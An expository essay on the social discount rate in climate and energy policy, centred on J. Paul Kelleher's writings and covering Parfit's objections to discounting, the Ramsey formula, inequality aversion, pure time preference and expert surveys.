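# J. Paul Kelleher on the social discount rate in energy and climate policy

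## The social discount rate and Kelleher's 2012 commentary on energy policy

J. Paul Kelleher is a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who writes on the ethics of climate and health policy. His work on how governments should weigh future costs and benefits includes a short 2012 commentary on energy policy, two 2017 articles, a 2024 handbook chapter, and his 2025 book *The Social Cost of Carbon*.

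The social discount rate (δ) is the yearly rate at which policy analysts lower the value of future consumption relative to present consumption. Consumption here means the money value of the goods and services that people enjoy in a period. Analysts need this rate whenever a policy's costs and benefits fall at different times. Climate policy is the extreme case, because people alive now pay to cut emissions while most of the harm they prevent lies far in the future.

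### How discounting works

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At 4 percent a year, $100 today grows to $104 next year, so an analyst who discounts at 4 percent treats $104 of benefit next year as worth $100 now. For a benefit or harm t years away, the analyst divides by (1 + δ) once for each year:

present value = future value / (1 + δ)^t

The rate also works as a hurdle, Kelleher's term in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024). With δ at 5 percent, giving up a dollar of consumption today is an improvement only if it brings more than $1.05 next year.

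The choice of discount rate hardly matters over a year or two, but over a century it can determine whether preventing harm seems worth the money. For example, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now has a present value of $249 at 1.4 percent, $19.80 at 4 percent, and $2.95 at 6 percent. An official using the 6 percent rate would refuse to spend $3 today to prevent that damage.

The highest and lowest of these rates come from the best-known dispute in climate economics. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the subject for the British government in 2006, used 1.4 percent, and the American economist William Nordhaus has used roughly 6. Kelleher's *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2017) notes that Nordhaus therefore values a climate harm a century away at one-hundredth of what Stern does, a figure taken from the economist Martin Weitzman's *A Review of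 The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). That figure fits continuous compounding, which gives a ratio of 99, while yearly compounding gives 84 ($249 against $2.95).

Kelleher also borrows an illustration from Nordhaus, who says that the $24 that bought Manhattan in 1626, invested at 4 percent after inflation, would by now buy all the land on the island. The lesson about compounding is sound, but the arithmetic is wrong. Over 382 years at 4 percent, $24 grows to about $77 million. Even restating the $24 as $1,000 in modern money gives only about $3 billion, a small fraction of what Manhattan's land is worth.

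Both Stern's rate and Nordhaus's are totals, and economists usually build such totals from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist who wrote on the question in 1928:

δ = ηg + ρ

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people grow richer. Their product, ηg, is the growth term, which is included in the discount rate because analysts expect future people to be richer. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), is a lower weight on future well-being itself, no matter how rich the people who enjoy it are.

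Weitzman reports that Stern assumed growth of 1.3 percent, an η of 1 and a ρ of 0.1 percent, which give a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Weitzman's own rough guess at what most economists would find reasonable was a "trio of twos": 2 percent growth, an η of 2 and a ρ of 2 percent, which give a rate of 6 percent. He adds that a ρ of zero also gives 6 percent if η is 3. Someone who rejects pure time preference can therefore arrive at the same discount rate as someone who accepts it.

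Weitzman shows how much the inputs matter by imagining a society that gives up 1 percent of national income now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of national income a century from now. Because the economy grows in the meantime, the 5 percent is a share of a larger income, and the present value of the benefit depends on how far δ exceeds g. With Stern's inputs, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, and each dollar spent yields about $4.50 of benefit in present value. With the trio of twos, the difference is 4 percentage points, and each dollar yields about 9 cents.

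Disagreements this large affect regulation. The social cost of carbon is today's monetary value of the lasting harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and American agencies have used it to judge climate rules. A Cato Institute article reports that the official estimate fell from $42 a ton under President Obama to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under President Biden. It attributes much of the change to discount rates.

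### The 2012 commentary

Kelleher's (2012) stated aim in *Energy Policy and the Social Discount Rate*, a six-page commentary in the journal *Ethics, Policy and Environment*, was to give a non-technical introduction to the main ethical issues and arguments about choosing a discount rate. Climate change made the rate famous, but he begins by writing that debates over nuclear energy and water resources had already brought out how much policy advice depends on it. In each of these fields, the choice of rate affects how much concern a society shows for its policies' effects on people in the future.

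The two older cases show that a high discount rate doesn't always favour the same political side. A dam is expensive to build and then supplies water and power for decades, so a high rate reduces the present value of its benefits and weakens the case for building it, which may please people who want to save the valley. A nuclear plant supplies power soon but leaves waste that stays dangerous for centuries, so a high rate reduces the present value of the harm and strengthens the case for the plant. At 5 percent, $1 billion of damage from leaking waste in 400 years has a present value of $3.34.

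Kelleher's title closely resembles that of "Energy Policy and the Further Future: The Social Discount Rate", a paper by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit from three decades earlier. The resemblance may only reflect a shared subject. Kelleher's references are a firmer link, since they include Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which has an appendix on the social discount rate. They also include John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Parfit's paper set the terms of most later philosophical argument about discounting.

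### Parfit's case against discounting for time

Parfit published a shortened version of his argument as *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* in 1981 and the complete version in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* in 1983. He argues that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". Distance in time often correlates with things that do matter morally, and he thinks every usual argument for discounting depends on one of them. Distance in space correlates with many of the same things, since people mostly live near their families and fellow citizens, yet nobody proposes discounting the effects of an act by some percentage per yard.

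Kelleher makes the same two objections to nearly every argument for discounting. First, a discount rate misstates the real reason for caring less about some distant effect. Second, that reason doesn't always vary with time, so a rate that depends only on time will sometimes give the wrong answer, even by the standards of the person using it. The second objection matters more to anyone who has a decision to make, because a rate can give the right answer even when it misstates the reason.

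Parfit argues that uncertainty about the far future does not justify discounting deaths, though many people give distant harms less weight because predictions about them are often wrong. Someone might believe that medicine will find a remedy for radiation exposure within four centuries, and hence that a leak 400 years from now is much less likely to kill anyone. That is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to hold that a death in 400 years, if it does happen, matters less than a death next year, which is what a discount rate on deaths implies. (Parfit reckons that at 5 percent one death next year outweighs a billion in 400 years. The correct figure is about 285 million, but the difference does not affect his argument.) He adds that the reliability of predictions does not decline by a steady percentage each year, and that some predictions become more likely to be true the further ahead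 one looks. One example is the prediction that a steel waste cask will have corroded through.

Kian Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, defends a positive discount rate on future well-being against Parfit, on the ground that it is rational to allow for radical changes in society. If the chance of such a change is the same every year, the allowance is a fixed yearly percentage. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent is an example, since it represents the risk of human extinction, as Kelleher explains in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*. Parfit's claim about steady percentages therefore has exceptions, but they give limited support for discounting. A rate of 0.1 percent lowers the weight of well-being a century from now by about a tenth. Justifying Weitzman's 2 percent by extinction risk alone would require assuming that humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving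 the century.

Economists put the most weight on the argument from opportunity cost. A benefit that arrives early can be invested to produce further benefits, which are lost if it is delayed. Parfit accepts this where reinvestment is possible but points out that it often is not. If an airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and they could not have invested that enjoyment to produce more later.

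His harder case is a policy that risks causing genetic deformities. Suppose that $100,000 would adequately compensate each child and that money earns 10 percent a year. A government would have to set aside about $91,000 now for a child born next year and about $15,000 for a child born in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate but no less bad. The lower cost is irrelevant if the government will never pay, perhaps because it cannot tell which deformities its policy caused. An analyst who has already included that cost in a discount rate may not notice that it is irrelevant.

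Kelleher reached a similar position in 2017. He prefers to count the consumption that an alternative investment would have yielded as a cost of the project, in the year when people would have enjoyed it. Opportunity cost is then no longer a reason to match the discount rate to market interest rates, but the analyst must still decide how to weigh consumption in different years.

Two of the remaining arguments concern what one generation owes another. Some economists say that without discounting, a tiny benefit that lasted forever could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit thinks the belief behind this worry is that morality can demand only so much of a generation, and that a discount rate expresses this belief badly. Suppose the same spending now could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. The sacrifice is the same either way, so the worry does not arise, yet a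 discount rate can still favour preventing the minor one. At 5 percent, a million deaths in 300 years count for less than one death today.

The other appeals to special relations. Most people think they may give their own children priority over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren too, though less. Parfit grants that this could support a discount for kinship. But he expects such a discount to level off, since it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth, and he doubts that it applies to grave harms. A government that expected a nuclear test to kill several people could not excuse the deaths by moving the test to the Indian Ocean, where the victims would be foreigners. Both points are reasons against a constant rate in climate policy, where the harms are grave and many of the victims are remote descendants. Neither shows that special relations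 are irrelevant, and Kelleher later stressed the difference between how good an outcome is and everything else that bears on what people ought to do.

Parfit's answer to the argument from democracy is his least complete. The argument is that if voters care less about the distant future, a democratic government should too. Parfit replies that a majority can be wrong, as it would be if it wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners killed in it. He distinguishes whether a community is justified in caring less from whether its government should overrule it. He is right, but an official who has to pick a rate must answer the second question, which Parfit sets aside. Weitzman raised the same complaint in 2007, when he called Stern's near-zero ρ "paternalistic". Kelleher has great sympathy with the philosophers here. He allows the other side one viable reply, that they are describing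 what the present generation prefers and not claiming that it is right, and he asks analysts who mean this to say so.

Parfit concludes that the arguments could at most support a discount rate as "a crude rule of thumb" that would often give wrong results. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly calls discount rates in climate policy "at best a poor proxy" for the moral considerations behind them. The Ramsey formula answers part of the objection by giving growth its own term. If analysts expect people to become poorer, g is negative and the growth term raises the weight of future consumption.

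Parfit also concedes most on the point that our successors may be richer. He accepts that an extra dollar generally does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, and he finds it plausible that even an equal benefit matters less when it goes to someone better off. He insists only that the reason for discounting is then wealth, so it no longer applies if our successors turn out no richer. His argument therefore applies mainly to ρ. If both sides of the Stern dispute set ρ to zero and kept their other inputs, Stern's rate would be 1.3 percent and Weitzman's would be 4 percent. The $1,000 of damage a century away would then be worth $275 at Stern's rate and $19.80 at Weitzman's. The growth term accounts for all of this remaining fourteenfold gap.

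## Discounting because future people will be richer

An extra $100 can buy food or medicine for someone living on $1,000 a year, but someone living on $100,000 would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and the growth term applies it across time. If people a century from now are much richer than people today, losing a dollar will harm them less.

### Deriving the Ramsey formula

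Economists usually express this pattern with a formula that turns a person's consumption, C, into a level of well-being, U:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

When η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of C instead. In every case, a small extra unit of consumption adds C^(−η) to well-being. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much well-being from an extra dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

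To get the discount rate, suppose consumption per person is C this year and C(1 + g) next year, and a policy takes one dollar from people this year and gives them z dollars next year. The loss in well-being is C^(−η). The gain is z × [C(1 + g)]^(−η), and an analyst who has a pure time preference also divides it by 1 + ρ. Setting the gain equal to the loss cancels C and leaves z = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η. The discount rate is the return at which the policy just breaks even, so z equals 1 + δ:

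1 + δ = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η ≈ 1 + ηg + ρ

The approximation on the right is the Ramsey formula, which works well for small rates. With Weitzman's trio of twos, it gives a discount rate of 6 percent, while the exact rate is 6.12 percent.

Over a century, the growth term alone can greatly reduce or increase the weight given to an extra dollar. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people in 100 years will be 7.2 times as rich as people today. With ρ = 0 and η = 2, an extra dollar for them counts for about 1/52 of a dollar today. If consumption instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, they will have 37 percent of what people have now, and an extra dollar for them counts for about 7.5 times as much as one today.

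This kind of discounting is compatible with equal concern for every generation's well-being, because when ρ is zero, a unit of well-being counts the same whenever someone enjoys it. Kelleher shows this by comparing the hurdle for well-being with the one for consumption. In the 2 percent case, a policy that takes one unit of well-being from people today has to give people in 100 years only a little more than one unit. A policy that costs people today one dollar has to give those future people more than $52, because they will be so rich that it takes $52 to raise their well-being as much as one dollar raises well-being today. Kelleher therefore accepts growth as a good reason to discount consumption, as Parfit did when he allowed that our successors' wealth could matter.

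### What η measures

In the derivation, η describes how much money benefits people. Kelleher points out that it often includes other considerations too, such as an aversion to inequality or extra weight for people who are worse off. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes the views behind these additions. Prioritarians think a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off, so they adjust each person's well-being before adding it up. Egalitarians think an outcome's value depends on how people's levels of well-being compare.

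A prioritarian can end up with a higher η. Suppose well-being rises with the square root of consumption, C, which corresponds to an η of 0.5. A prioritarian might then score each person's well-being, w, as −1/w, which gives much more weight to gains at the bottom. The value of an extra dollar is now proportional to C^(−1.5), so the η in the Ramsey formula is 1.5. With 2 percent growth and no pure time preference, the discount rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. Two analysts can therefore agree about how consumption affects well-being and still use different discount rates. The prioritarian's is higher because the people who would gain from climate policy are, by assumption, richer than the people who pay for it.

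Economists also use η to describe how much people dislike risk. In *Siblings, not triplets* (2009), Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people in different places, and inequality over time, and found that attitudes to the three were only weakly correlated. So how much people pay to avoid risk may be a poor guide to the η that belongs in a discount rate.

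The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, argues that discount rates should come from economic forecasts together with a society's conception of distributive justice. That makes η partly an ethical choice, and an example helps to test it. Suppose one person lives on $1,000 and loses 1 percent of it, or $10, while another lives on $100,000 and loses 50 percent, or $50,000. If η is 1, equal percentage losses are equally bad, so the $50,000 loss is about 69 times as bad as the $10 loss. If η is about 2, the two losses are equally bad. (At η = 2, well-being is −1/C, and it falls by about 0.00001 in both cases.)

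Those who find that too much concern for the poorer person have a reason to choose an η below 2. Accepting that much concern means accepting what it implies about inequality today. At η = 2, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a person on $1,000 as to a person on $100,000, so transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would do good even if 99.9 percent of it were lost in the transfer. Tarsney observes that people who discount for growth are seldom eager to apply the same reasoning to present-day transfers. He allows that they can reply, for instance, that large transfers might violate people's rights or that governments might have special responsibilities to their own citizens. But these replies rest on something other than how much good a dollar does, and if rights can limit transfers to the poor, they can also limit what present people may do to their successors.

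### Harm to people who are richer

At η = 2, the $10 loss and the $50,000 loss look equally bad if nobody caused them. If the poorer person had caused the richer one's loss, many people would think this mattered too. A poor man who burns down a rich man's barn owes him something, even if the rich man has other barns.

The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly in 1982 that a future generation may be richer than the present one and still be wronged by the pollution it inherits. This is a serious objection to using the growth term alone to decide climate policy, because the term measures how much a dollar of damage lowers well-being but not whether present people are entitled to inflict it.

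Changing η is less clearly the right remedy. In a survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, one philosopher proposed an η of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. An η of 0 removes the growth term, but it also removes any extra concern for poor victims, since a dollar lost by a starving farmer then counts the same as one lost by a millionaire. Treating the duty not to harm as a separate consideration avoids this problem. Greaves notes that economists who look for the best value function already set aside questions about rights, because the function ranks outcomes by how good they are.

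### Whose consumption grows?

The growth term also depends on a forecast of g. *Discounting for Climate Change (2009)*, a paper from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, found that η and growth are numerically as important as pure time preference in estimates of the social cost of carbon. One philosopher in the 2023 survey guessed that long-run growth would be between 2 percent and −2 percent a year. With ρ = 0 and η = 2, an extra dollar in a century would count as much as 1/52 of a dollar today at the higher growth rate and $57 today at the lower one.

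Climate change lowers g. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, criticised a 2017 report by the US National Academies for using growth in economic output in the formula, which requires growth in consumption after climate damages. In one of the report's examples, ρ is 1.1 percent, η is 0.88 and output grows by 2.2 percent a year, which gives a discount rate of 3.04 percent. Kelleher and Wagner assumed that each degree of warming costs 1.2 percent of output, so 5 degrees by 2100 costs 6 percent. The discount rate then falls to 2.97 percent, and the social cost of carbon rises by about 3.4 percent. With an η of 4, the top of Dasgupta's range, the social cost of carbon rises by up to 13 percent.

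The correction is small because the assumed damages are small. If warming halved output by 2100, annual growth would be about 0.8 percentage points lower, and at η = 2 the discount rate would fall by about 1.6 points.

Tarsney objects that even an accurate average can be misleading, because the people whom climate change harms most may not share in the growth. Suppose average consumption is $10,000 today and grows by 2 percent a year, but a farmer who loses her crops in 100 years lives on $2,000. With ρ = 0 and η = 2, the growth term counts a dollar of her loss as 1/52 of a dollar to an average person today. Based on her own consumption, it should count as $25, which is more than 1,000 times as much.

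The standard framework rules out such cases by assuming that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount. Kelleher adopts this assumption in his 2024 chapter but calls it "obviously false". Greaves, who also uses it for most of her survey, calls it "far from innocuous".

Tarsney gives another, especially clear example of the problem with using time as a stand-in for wealth. One person will receive a benefit in 50 years and another will receive the same benefit in 100, and both will consume half as much as the giver does now. If η is 1, each benefit is worth twice what it would be worth to the giver. To express this as a yearly discount rate, an analyst would need −1.4 percent for the earlier benefit and −0.7 percent for the later one. The analyst uses the number of years to set each rate, and then it cancels out in the calculation, so the rates add nothing to what the analyst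 already knew about how poor the recipients are.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have tried to build inequality into the discount rate. They conclude that the long-run rate should approach the one suited to the worst-off beneficiaries in the worst scenario. Tarsney accepts the reasoning but thinks it supports his objection, because the worst-off may be about as poor in 200 years as in 100. If so, an analyst again learns little about what a benefit is worth from its date.

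He also doubts that one measure of consumption can cover everything that climate change threatens. Kelleher explains that economic models commonly assume people spend each extra dollar on the same mix of goods, so someone who consumes twice as much has twice as much of everything. Economic growth can produce more clothes and phones but not more tropical islands. Tarsney argues that wilderness and endangered species may keep their value, or gain value, as people grow richer. The same goes for human life, since richer people are willing to give up more to avoid an early death.

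These are strong objections to using one average growth rate for every climate harm, but they don't refute the reason for the growth term. An analyst can apply C^(−η) directly to each group that gains or loses, and the farmer's loss then gets a high weight because she is poor. But the analyst then has to forecast who will be poor, which analysts could ignore when using a single discount rate. Tarsney would go further and have analysts separately report lost consumption, environmental losses, deaths and the risk of global catastrophe.

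### What economists and philosophers recommend

Nesje and colleagues asked experts what values they would use for projects with effects more than 100 years away. In 2014 they surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting and received 197 responses. In 2016 and 2017 they put the same questions to 46 philosophers, and 29 took part. Most of the economists gave numbers, but only 15 philosophers did, and between 10 and 14 of them answered each question.

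| | Economists, mean | Economists, median | Philosophers, mean | Philosophers, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, g (%) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| η | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Pure time preference, ρ (%) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Risk-free interest rate (%) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Social discount rate, δ (%) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Weight on ethical considerations (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 78.5 | 80 |

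With the median answers in the Ramsey formula, the economists' growth term is 1.6 percent and their discount rate is 2.1 percent. The philosophers' growth term is about 2 percent and makes up their whole rate. The two rates are close because the philosophers' lower ρ and higher η roughly offset each other. When Nesje and colleagues ran each group's median ρ and η through an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $219 a ton for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. Warming reached about 1.4 degrees by 2100 in both cases.

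The agreement is weaker than it looks, because only 11 philosophers recommended a discount rate and none of them held the pair of values that produced the $219 figure. Few experts in either group seem to rely on the Ramsey formula alone. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, the working-paper version of the study, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report that only 21 percent of economists and 22 percent of philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own ηg + ρ. The economists' recommendations were on average about 1 percentage point lower than the formula implied. One economist reported using an extended version of the formula that allows for uncertainty.

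*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy (2026)* still describes the debate over which discount rate to use as unresolved. *What is the general Welfare? (2025)* points out that researchers could in principle ask living people how they value equity between generations, but that analysts do not choose discount rates this way.

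## Pure time preference and what the growth term cannot express

The economists and philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed differed over pure time preference (ρ), and that difference would remain even if the economy never grew. With ρ at 1 percent, a policy that takes one unit of well-being from someone today has to give 1.01 units to someone next year, or 2.7 units to someone a century from now, to rank as highly as doing nothing. If the recipient benefits today, one unit is enough. Kelleher wrote in 2024 that a positive ρ "discriminates against future well-being".

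That may be less of a flat rejection than it sounds, because Kelleher had argued in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017) that a positive ρ might still be defensible, depending on what the analyst is trying to rank. The article returns to questions from his 2012 commentary, and both works cite Robert Lind's 1982 writing on discounting in energy policy. But the article does not list the commentary among its references, so any influence is an inference. The 2017 article is also more exact, since it is about ρ. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, notes that Kelleher in 2012, like Parfit before him, was imprecise about whether ρ or the whole discount rate should be zero.

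### Two kinds of ranking

Economists who use the Ramsey formula start from a value function, which gives every possible path of consumption a score so that they can rank the paths. The usual one is:

value = sum over all years t of N_t × U(C_t) / (1 + ρ)^t

N_t is the number of people alive in year t, and U(C_t) is each person's well-being. Kelleher distinguishes two accounts of what it means for one path to score higher than another.

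A goodness ordering ranks paths only by how good they make the world, from no one's particular standpoint. Kelleher rejects a positive ρ for this ordering. A year of hunger in 2125 is as bad as an equally severe year of hunger today, and a ranking made from no particular point in time has no present from which to discount the later year.

A Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering, which Kelleher names after Partha Dasgupta and Tjalling Koopmans, also counts the duties and permissions of particular agents. He marks the ordering with an asterisk when it is meant to settle what ought to be done. Suppose a mother has one dose of medicine, and a stranger would benefit from it slightly more than her daughter would. A goodness ordering favours the stranger. A ranking that includes what the mother may do for her own child could favour the daughter without implying that the daughter's health matters more to the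 world. If a generation may likewise limit what it gives up for its successors, a positive ρ might express that permission. Kelleher leaves open whether a positive ρ is justified in this kind of ordering.

### Excessive sacrifice

The best-known argument for giving the present generation such a permission is that endless future benefits could otherwise justify any sacrifice today. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that if ρ were zero, people should save at least two-thirds of their income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

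Such a figure follows from a simple model. If output is proportional to capital and ρ is zero, the best savings rate is 1/η, so an η of 1.5 gives two-thirds. More generally, if capital earns a return of r, the best savings rate is (r − ρ) / (ηr). With the same η and a return of 4 percent, raising ρ from zero to 2 percent cuts the best savings rate from two-thirds to one-third.

Rawls, the philosopher Simon Caney, and Parfit with the economist Tyler Cowen regard this use of ρ as an ad hoc repair. On their account, a utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, finds that maximizing the total requires too much saving, and then gives future people's well-being less weight until the required saving looks reasonable. They think that if utilitarianism requires too much, the theory is at fault. Caney adds that when a person lives does not affect how deserving she is or how pressing her needs are.

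Kelleher replies that many economists never held the utilitarian theory they are said to be repairing. Ramsey was a utilitarian, but many of his successors kept only his mathematics. Koopmans, for example, showed in 1960 that a few axioms for ranking endless streams of consumption lead to a function of the same form as Ramsey's. Mintz-Woo explains that one can test those axioms against moral intuition without assuming that morality is about maximising well-being. An economist who starts from the axioms can set ρ above zero partly to avoid demanding too much of present people. In his other 2017 article, Kelleher calls it "highly misleading" to assume that a positive ρ must express indifference to people merely because they live later.

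This answers the charge of inconsistency but does little to justify any particular ρ. Someone who picks 2 percent because it gives a tolerable savings rate has derived ρ from a belief about how much a generation must save, and still has to defend that belief.

Counting duties can also lower ρ. The American economist William Cline set it at zero, arguing that people who emit greenhouse gases injure others and that the victims' later dates of birth do not excuse the harm. Arrow's complaint is about how much people must save to benefit their successors, but a person may be free to keep most of her income and still have no right to dump waste on a neighbour's land. Mintz-Woo instead attributes Cline's zero to impartiality between times, which would also suit a goodness ordering. Stern has a different reason for his 0.1 percent, which allows for the chance of extinction but gives full weight to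 anyone who does live.

### Broome's objections

Kelleher considers three further objections from the Oxford philosopher John Broome and concludes that none of them rules out a positive ρ in every case.

One puzzle concerns the novelist Thomas Hardy, who died in 1928 and whom people still read. If lasting fame is good for a writer, it is hard to say whether the good belongs to the years when he wrote or to the years when others admire his books. An analyst who discounts well-being by date has to choose. The puzzle matters less for climate policy because most of the harms, such as hunger and illness, happen to people at fairly definite times.

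Broome's objection from reversals of value is more serious. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, discusses Broome's example of people who lived before Caesar's wars and looked ahead to the World Wars. At a ρ of 1 percent, they would have counted one death in Caesar's wars as worse than 390 million deaths in the Second World War. People today think the World Wars were far worse. The verdict changes even without new information, since a Roman who knew exactly what would happen would still have judged Caesar's wars to be worse.

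This is fatal for a goodness ordering, because how good the world is cannot depend on the date of the person judging it. But a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering is supposed to vary with the agent. Two parents can each put their own child first without either being irrational, and two generations might do the same. The difference does create a practical problem, because a government may adopt a plan for the next century while knowing that its successors, who are also permitted to favor their own generation, will want to abandon it.

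Broome also argues that economists who worry about excessive sacrifice don't need ρ, because they can raise η instead. In the savings model, doubling η from 1.5 to 3 cuts the savings rate from two-thirds to one-third, exactly as a ρ of 2 percent did. Raising η works there because the people who benefit from saving are richer than the people who save. Kelleher answers with a case in which the beneficiaries are poorer than the savers.

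### The volcano

Suppose that everyone consumes 100 units a year, and that a volcano will erupt in 174 years and reduce everyone's consumption to 80 from then on. People can prevent the eruption, but doing so would reduce everyone's consumption to 85 from now on. The population stays the same size.

With η at 1, a fall from 100 to 85 lowers each person's well-being by 0.163 units a year, while having 85 instead of 80 raises it by 0.061. So about 2.7 years of benefit after the eruption date make up for one year of sacrifice before it. With ρ at zero, Prevention ranks higher if humanity lasts more than about 467 years beyond that date.

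The figure falls to about 418 years at η = 2 and about 337 at η = 4, so a higher η strengthens the case for the sacrifice. Without Prevention, consumption stays flat and then falls, so g is never positive and the growth term never counts against future people. At η = 2, an extra unit of consumption for someone living on 80 is worth 1.56 times as much as one for someone living on 100.

Pure time preference has the opposite effect. With η at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, Prevention never ranks higher, even if humanity lasts forever, because the benefits are worth only about 8 percent of the costs. An analyst who kept ρ at 1 percent would have to raise η to about 29 to overturn that result.

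Broome is therefore wrong if he means that η can always substitute for ρ. It is much less clear that the present generation deserves protection in this case. Prevention would require present people to live on 85, the same as everyone else, and refusing it would leave their successors with less. Arrow had a different case in mind, in which poorer people save for richer ones, and a higher η does help there.

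A yearly rate is also an odd way to express a generation's permission to favour itself. People living 150 years from now would also make sacrifices for Prevention, and a ρ of 1 percent cuts the weight of those sacrifices to 22 percent of their full value. If present people may favour themselves, it is more natural to give them extra weight and everyone later equal weight. Suppose each of the first 30 years counts ten times as much as any later year. At η = 1, Prevention would then rank higher if humanity lasted at least about 1,190 years after the eruption date. That is much longer than the 467 years needed when all years count equally, but with a ρ of 1 percent Prevention would never rank higher.

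### Partiality and risk

A steadily falling weight would make more sense if people's ties to future generations weakened steadily. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) defends such a view in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, based on the discount for kinship that Parfit discussed. (The title borrows a phrase from Stern, and its δ is written ρ here.) The draft version draws on Kelleher's point that a value function need not be impartial between agents.

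Mogensen replies to Caney that he cares more about his wife than about other people but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. He also disputes Parfit's claim that special relations make no difference to grave harms. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if that person is your own child.

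Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off, and he sets the limit by comparing distant descendants with living strangers. At a ρ of 1.5 percent, one unit of well-being today counts as much as 1,710 units in 500 years. Distant descendants should not count for less than strangers do now, so anyone who accepts that ratio must also favour a member of their own group over 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds this excessive and suggests that the weight on future well-being should never fall below 1/500.

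Kinship also seems to have little bearing on a central choice in climate policy. Someone in a rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad now and protecting poor people abroad in the future. If both groups are strangers to her, kinship gives her no reason to put the living first.

Mogensen answers that the relevant agent is the whole of present humanity. He imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. Each has one child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone alive now could have a shared reason to favour the next generation, since its members will be their children.

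The analogy suits a climate treaty better than a decision by one national government, because most of that country's citizens are not the parents of the people their emissions will harm. Mogensen also leaves open whether a reason that humanity has as a whole gives any individual or country a reason to act. He concedes that kinship does not remove Arrow's worry. With a floor of 1/500, Prevention must eventually rank higher in the volcano case, after at most 233,000 years at η = 1, and a large enough future population can still outweigh the present one in other cases.

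Risk gives a separate reason for a positive ρ that does not depend on favouring anyone. Mintz-Woo extends Stern's allowance for extinction to any event that lies outside the economic model and after which the choice between the policies under comparison makes no further difference. He starts with Stern's 0.1 percent, then adds 0.01 percent for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01 percent for the chance that people live somewhere sheltered from the climate, such as under domes. The total is 0.12 percent.

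Broome would prefer analysts to list each possible outcome with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo replies that a discount rate gives the same ranking of policies without having to put a value on human extinction. That is convenient, though the figures are guesses. He also equates an even chance of extinction by 2100 with a rate of 0.42 percent a year, but the correct rate is about 0.85 percent.

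Prevention is still worthwhile in the volcano case at his rate of 0.12 percent and η = 1. If nothing else limits how long humanity lasts, the expected benefits are about 1.6 times the costs. Prevention stops being worthwhile only when ρ exceeds about 0.18 percent, so someone who wants to protect present people with a rate of 1 percent needs a further argument.

Mintz-Woo doubts that moral philosophy can supply exact values for η and ρ. Philosophers can argue for special values such as zero, but he knows of no argument from moral principles for an η of exactly 2, or for most values of ρ. He would give more weight to the judgment of people who know how changing these values affects policy. This is a difficulty for anyone who uses a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering, because a permission to limit one's sacrifices does not imply any particular value of ρ.

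### Should economists rank anything except goodness?

Kelleher ends the 2017 article by arguing that welfare economics may be fit to produce only goodness orderings. If sound, this argument would rule out a positive ρ in much of the field. Welfare economists describe each possible state of the world by listing how well off each person is, and then rank the lists. These lists leave out who caused what, and duties often depend on that.

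Suppose consumption falls from 100 to 80 after 174 years, in one world because of a volcano and in another because earlier people burned coal. The value function gives both paths the same score because their consumption levels are the same. Cline's argument from harm, however, applies only to the coal case. An analyst could lower ρ for that case, but this would use a weight on time to represent a fact about responsibility, and Parfit's complaint that discount rates misstate our reasons would apply again.

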